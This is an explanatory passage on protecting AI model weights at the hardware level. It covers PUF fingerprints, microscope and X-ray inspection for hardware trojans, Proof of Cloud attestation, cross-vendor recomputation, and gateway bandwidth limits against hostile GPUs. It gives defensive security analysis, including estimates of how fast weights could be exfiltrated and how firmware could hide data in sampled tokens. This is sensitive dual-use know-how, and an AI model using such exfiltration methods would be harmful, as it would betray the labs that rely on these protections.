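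An SRAM PUF has only as many responses as memory cells, so an attacker who can read them all can store a complete copy. Other designs accept so many challenges that nobody could record every response, but an attacker may be able to train a model on some responses and predict the rest. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends measuring how many responses an attacker needs to reach a given accuracy, because a PUF that can be predicted from a thousand responses is much weaker than one that requires a million. Tee and Happel's seeded program works much like this second type of PUF, so it needs the same test.

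A PUF protects better against later copying than against a dishonest chipmaker. The chipmaker designs the circuit and writes the firmware that reads it, so it could record the circuit's responses at the factory or substitute a circuit whose responses it can calculate.

### Photographing the circuits

A buyer can check the silicon more directly by taking apart a few chips and comparing them with the design. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) tested this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. One team introduced ten differences between each chip and its design file by adding or replacing logic cells, the small standard blocks that make up a circuit. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and searched for the changes.

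Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Photographing one or two square millimetres of each chip took 23 to 53 hours of microscope time. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would take about three and a half years to cover the 814 square millimetres of an H100, whose features are much finer.

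Better microscopes might not find every change. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied the same images and found cells with different functions that look alike. The 28-nanometre design had five such pairs, most of them cells that give opposite outputs. The researchers swapped two cells in the design of a small processor, which made the circuit that checks a program's privileges always approve. They didn't manufacture the altered processor, and more expensive imaging might distinguish some of the cells. Designers can also avoid using cells that look alike.

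X-rays can show finer detail in three dimensions. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes imaging part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The researchers had to cut out a sample less than five thousandths of a millimetre across. Collecting the data took 40 hours, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), although a brighter X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. Even at one hour per sample, one machine would need more than 4,000 years to image a whole H100 in samples of that size.

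Buyers would prefer to inspect the chips they will use, but methods that leave a chip intact show much less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that chip companies have no good way to inspect intact chips quickly in their own laboratories at resolutions below 500 nanometres. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, uses a modified digital camera to photograph chips through the back in infrared light, which passes through silicon. This works on a finished product but only shows features down to about a thousandth of a millimetre. It might reveal a substituted chip or a large added circuit, but not a few changed transistors.

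Destroying a sample also says little about a change to only a few chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and the buyer examines *n* of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were altered, the buyer would have to destroy 299 to have a 95% chance that at least one of them was altered. At an illustrative $30,000 each, those 299 chips would cost about $9 million.

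### Hidden functions in genuine silicon

None of these methods is likely to reveal a function that the chipmaker hid in the design. A GPU with a hidden circuit still has a stable fingerprint, which the owner would record as genuine on delivery. A timed challenge can detect extra work during the test, but not a circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal. SAGE assumes that the hardware is sound.

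Imaging comes closest to revealing a hidden function, because the circuit is physically there. But Puschner et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume the design is honest and look for departures from it. If Nvidia's own design file contained the hidden function, the chip would match the file. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the circuits from the images and work out what they all do without relying on Nvidia's description, which is hardly realistic for a whole GPU.

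### Proof of Cloud

A laboratory may also want evidence that a server is in a building where strangers can't tamper with it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) get this evidence from the cloud provider, which certifies the key of each server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The researchers built the system on Intel servers rented from Google Cloud without Google's usual software.

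When the server starts, Intel hardware records measurements of the host's software in the TPM. The host runs a software TPM for the confidential virtual machine, and the software TPM's signing key works only if those measurements are correct. The virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its Intel attestation report. The verifier checks that the Intel report and the TPM evidence refer to the same key and the same start-up measurements. If an operator runs the virtual machine in a workshop and uses TPM evidence from a server in the cloud, the report and the evidence should not match.

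Proof of Cloud therefore relies on Intel's keys and the cloud provider's keys. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly exclude back doors by hardware vendors. They also assume that the provider won't physically attack its own servers, because it would lose more in business than it could gain from the attack. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial company, but less so if a government orders the attack.

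The method would make Nvidia's keys less useful to an attacker outside the data centre, who would also have to imitate a server there. It might not stop an attacker who could also forge Intel's reports. That attacker could rent a genuine server from the same provider and put the hash of that server's TPM key into a forged report. Rezabek and colleagues' security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signatures. The method also doesn't cover the GPU, so the laboratory would still need a reliable link between the GPU and the server.

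### Recomputing results on another maker's hardware

A laboratory can check a GPU's work by repeating some of it on a chip from another company. It might rerun a random 1% of the requests sent to a model on AMD's or Google's accelerators. If the Nvidia GPUs had returned 300 falsified answers, the laboratory would have about a 95% chance of rechecking at least one of them. If they had returned only one falsified answer, even an important one, the chance would be 1%.

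The comparison must allow for small differences because, as Monfared and colleagues point out, different models of GPU round numbers slightly differently. A language model generates text one token at a time, so a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. The laboratory should therefore give both chips the same preceding text at each step and compare the scores they calculate for the next token.

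Recomputation tests whether results are correct. It doesn't identify the chip that did the work, as Alpay and Alpay note about one such scheme. It also can't show that the chip kept the weights secret, because a GPU could calculate every answer correctly while copying the weights elsewhere. The second chip, which repeats the work, needs the weights too, so the laboratory has to trust another company not to leak them.

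But recomputation can make it harder to smuggle data out in the answers. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and hostile firmware could use those choices to encode a hidden message. If the laboratory fixes the random numbers in advance, the second chip can predict nearly every token. To hide data without risking discovery, the firmware would then have to use only the tokens that rounding differences leave uncertain.

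### Treating the GPU as hostile

The laboratory could instead assume that the GPU will leak the weights if it can, and leave it no way to send them out. It would keep the servers in its own guarded building, search people and equipment on the way out, and destroy old storage devices. Servers for internal research might have no outside connection. If a model serves customers, its answers have to leave, so all outgoing data would pass through one gateway that strictly limits the amount. The gateway should not depend on Nvidia's hardware or keys.

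Suppose the weights take up *S* bytes, the gateway lets out *R* bits per second, and the attacker can use a share *h* of that for stolen data. The theft takes

*T* = 8*S* / (*Rh*) seconds

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 10¹² bytes.

| Outgoing limit | Share the attacker can use | Time to steal one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | All | 13 minutes |
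| 1 gigabit per second | All | 2.2 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1% | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | All | 93 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 1% | 25 years |

A limit of one megabit per second allows about 31,000 tokens of plain text per second, at four bytes per token. That would serve roughly 600 people at once at 50 tokens per second each. A service with 600,000 simultaneous users would need about a gigabit per second, and an attacker who could use only 1% of that capacity could still extract the weights in days. Strict limits are therefore much more practical for an internal research model than for a popular product.

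The attacker could also halve the time needed to send the weights by compressing each parameter from eight bits to four, with some loss of quality. If the laboratory runs the same model at 100 sites, hostile GPUs at each site could send a different hundredth of the weights, so the laboratory has to limit the total output from all sites. It should also limit how much each customer can receive, since the thief may be a paying customer who gets the stolen data in the model's answers.

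A limit on outgoing data does little to protect a short secret. A 256-bit decryption key could leave in less than a millisecond at one megabit per second, and an attacker who already has a copy of the encrypted weights needs only that key to unlock them. The laboratory should therefore guard the encrypted file as well, and preferably carry it to the site by hand.

Even when isolated, a hostile GPU could still give false answers or stop working, perhaps when a customer's request contains a particular phrase. Isolation also depends on who controls the building, since a customer who hosts the model may be able to bypass the gateway.

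Attestation is still worth using in a guarded facility. Most thieves don't have Nvidia's keys, so a valid report helps keep out counterfeit GPUs and unapproved firmware. It also confirms that confidential mode is on. Confidential mode keeps the weights from the laboratory's own system administrators, who are already past the guards and might be able to change the gateway's settings. If the laboratory recorded seeded fingerprints on delivery, somebody with a copied device key would also have to imitate the chip's physical behaviour.

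Someone who controlled Nvidia's keys could defeat the checks that rely on them, but would still have to get past the guards and the gateway. The laboratory should therefore keep the same limit on outgoing data even when every GPU passes attestation.
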